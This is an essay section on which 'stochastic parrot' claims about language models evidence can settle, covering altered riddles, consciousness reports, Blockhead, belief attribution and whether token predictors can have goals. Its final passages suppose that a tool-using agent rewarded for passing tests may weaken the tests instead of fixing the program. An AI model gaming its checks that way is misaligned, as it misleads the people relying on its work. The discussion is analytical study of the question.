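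A wrong answer to an altered question suggests that a model relied on a familiar pattern in that case, but it is only weak evidence that the model can't reason. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. Frequent failures across many altered problems would be much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability to reason.

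Some failures have little to do with the ability being tested. A model may receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare its trouble counting the Rs to a problem with perception.

### When a model says that it is conscious

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that when a model reports conscious experience, explaining the report by the model's training plausibly competes with explaining it by a mental state. The training text contains many descriptions of pain, joy and boredom, so a model could learn to write "I feel sad" whether or not it felt anything. If it is equally likely to write this in both cases, the sentence is no evidence of feeling. This removes one reason for thinking that the model is conscious, but it doesn't show that the model isn't.

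The same concession doesn't extend to arithmetic or logic. A system that keeps giving correct answers to new sums is doing at least part of what people mean by adding, since its training text can't directly supply the answer to a sum that nobody has written down. But a system can write about pain without being in pain, because the training text can supply the words.

An argument that a model's behavior can't be explained by a mental state must identify something that state requires and show that the model lacks it. Language models clearly lack bodies, but researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires one. According to the parrot argument, understanding requires a history of keeping track of other people's intentions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may well have learned to represent people's intentions, especially during RLHF, and that it is hard to prove they haven't.

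In a footnote, they compare the parrot argument with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so Putnam denies that the line in itself represents anyone. The comparison supports the parrot argument on intention, but it fails in another respect, because the ant would have left the same line if Churchill had never lived. A model's sentences about Churchill depend on what people wrote about him, which depended partly on what he did.

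### Which parrot claims can evidence settle?

People now use "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims. Some are about what a network does, and others depend mainly on what someone means by understanding, belief or a goal:

| Claim about a language model | What would settle it | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| It only follows the frequencies with which tokens succeed one another | Examining the network | False of several networks that researchers have examined closely |
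| It lacks the internal steps that reasoning requires | Examining the network, once someone says which steps | Depends on the steps |
| Its abilities collapse on unfamiliar problems | Tests on new problems | True of some models and tasks, but not in general |
| It can't revise its beliefs, because its weights are fixed | Partly tests, partly a view of what revision is | Models adapt within a conversation without changing their weights |
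| It has no goals | Partly tests, partly a view of what a goal is | Some models make short-range plans; longer-term goals are disputed |
| It can't answer for what it says | A view of responsibility, and the law | Largely separate from ability |
| It lacks consciousness or a soul | A theory of consciousness or of the soul | Not settled by the fact that it predicts tokens |

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A language model that reads a limited stretch of text is a Markov chain if the whole stretch counts as the state. This fact is easy to confuse with the claim about frequencies, but there are far too many possible stretches for any model to store a separate row of frequencies for each. Calling the model a Markov chain doesn't explain how it calculates its probabilities.

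The claim about fixed weights was already doubtful when the 2021 paper appeared. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Ordinary in-context learning doesn't outlast the text the model is reading, so a critic may object that only lasting changes count as revising a belief. But that objection is about long-term memory, which developers can partly provide by letting a model save notes and read them later.

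Because people use "parrot" for all these claims, they can easily move between them without noticing. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are strong evidence against the view that language models can't handle anything unfamiliar, but they are irrelevant to whether anyone is accountable for what a chatbot tells a patient. Someone who calls a chatbot a parrot because no one is accountable for what it says may leave a listener believing that it can't do mathematics.

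### Good answers are not proof of understanding

Someone can reject the argument from token prediction and still doubt that a particular model understands what it writes. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a program, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge might say. Blockhead would converse like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks up replies. It could return those replies as next-token probabilities, so "next-token predictor", read as a description of the interface, fits Blockhead as well as it fits a system that understands.

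Millière and Buckner propose assuming that a language model is only a Blockhead, a system that looks up stored responses, until evidence shows otherwise. They conclude that language models do more than this, because they can combine patterns flexibly to produce new text. But memorization may explain particular successes. Deep networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, so a model may score well on a published test only because it saw the answers in training.

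Grzankowski and colleagues start from the opposite default. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that someone with a lifelong pen pal would never need to see them to infer that they had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to deny this just because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. But there is reason to be more cautious about a language model's letters, because developers trained the model on the kind of writing from which people infer minds. It might therefore write convincing letters even if it lacks whatever usually produces them. People's readiness to see a mind is also a poor guide on its own, since, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge, even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could fool people.

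They finally defend a modest view, which allows people to attribute beliefs and desires to a model if it meets the conditions of some plausible, undemanding account of those states. One such account, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, treats a belief as an internal state that has a content, can be true or false, and has the effects people expect beliefs to have. Researchers can partly test whether a model has such states. The Othello network has a state that represents the colour of each disc, can be wrong, and changes the network's moves when researchers edit it. But beliefs also combine with desires to produce actions, and a network that only predicts legal moves shows little evidence of desires. They think consciousness and moral agency probably require much more, and they don't claim that current models have rich mental lives.

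### Can a token predictor have goals or do harm?

A token predictor can be dangerous even if it can't want anything, though people sometimes assume otherwise. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that language models have no understanding, and it still describes many dangers they pose. A model can repeat prejudices from its training text to readers who take them as someone's considered view. Extremists could use one to fill a message board so that new recruits feel surrounded by people who agree with them. Attackers can sometimes extract personal information that a model has memorized.

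One of the paper's examples shows that a system can cause harm with little understanding. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and readers assumed it was what he meant.

Whether a token predictor can have goals is a separate question. *Against LLM Reductionism* considers it with a thought experiment in which 100,000 chimpanzees live in isolation and take a test in predicting the next word of internet text. Only the best 1% reproduce, and this continues for a trillion years. The essay suggests, but does not conclude, that the resulting creatures might reason well and know a great deal about humans, and that they might also want to predict words correctly or try to influence the world to make text easier to predict.

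The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker for motives than for knowledge. A chimpanzee has to stay alive and make an effort on the test, so selection could favour wanting to succeed. In pretraining, the program adjusts the network's weights directly, and the network's predictions don't affect which text it receives next. Pretraining therefore doesn't directly reward influencing the world, although the network may still learn to represent the goals of people described in the text.

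Reinforcement learning with tools rewards effects on the world. If developers reward an agent whenever a program passes its tests, training makes the agent more likely to use whatever commands lead to that result, which may include weakening the tests as well as repairing the program. We can ask whether the agent now has a goal, in the limited sense that it finds different ways to the same result, without first deciding whether it is conscious or has beliefs like a person's.

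To find out, researchers could block the agent's usual route and see whether it takes another. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude, it more often wrote a different line that still rhymed. That experiment concerned one line of verse, so it is not evidence of longer-term aims. An agent working on software for several hours would be a more demanding test, and knowing that it predicts tokens wouldn't help forecast what it would do when its first approach failed.
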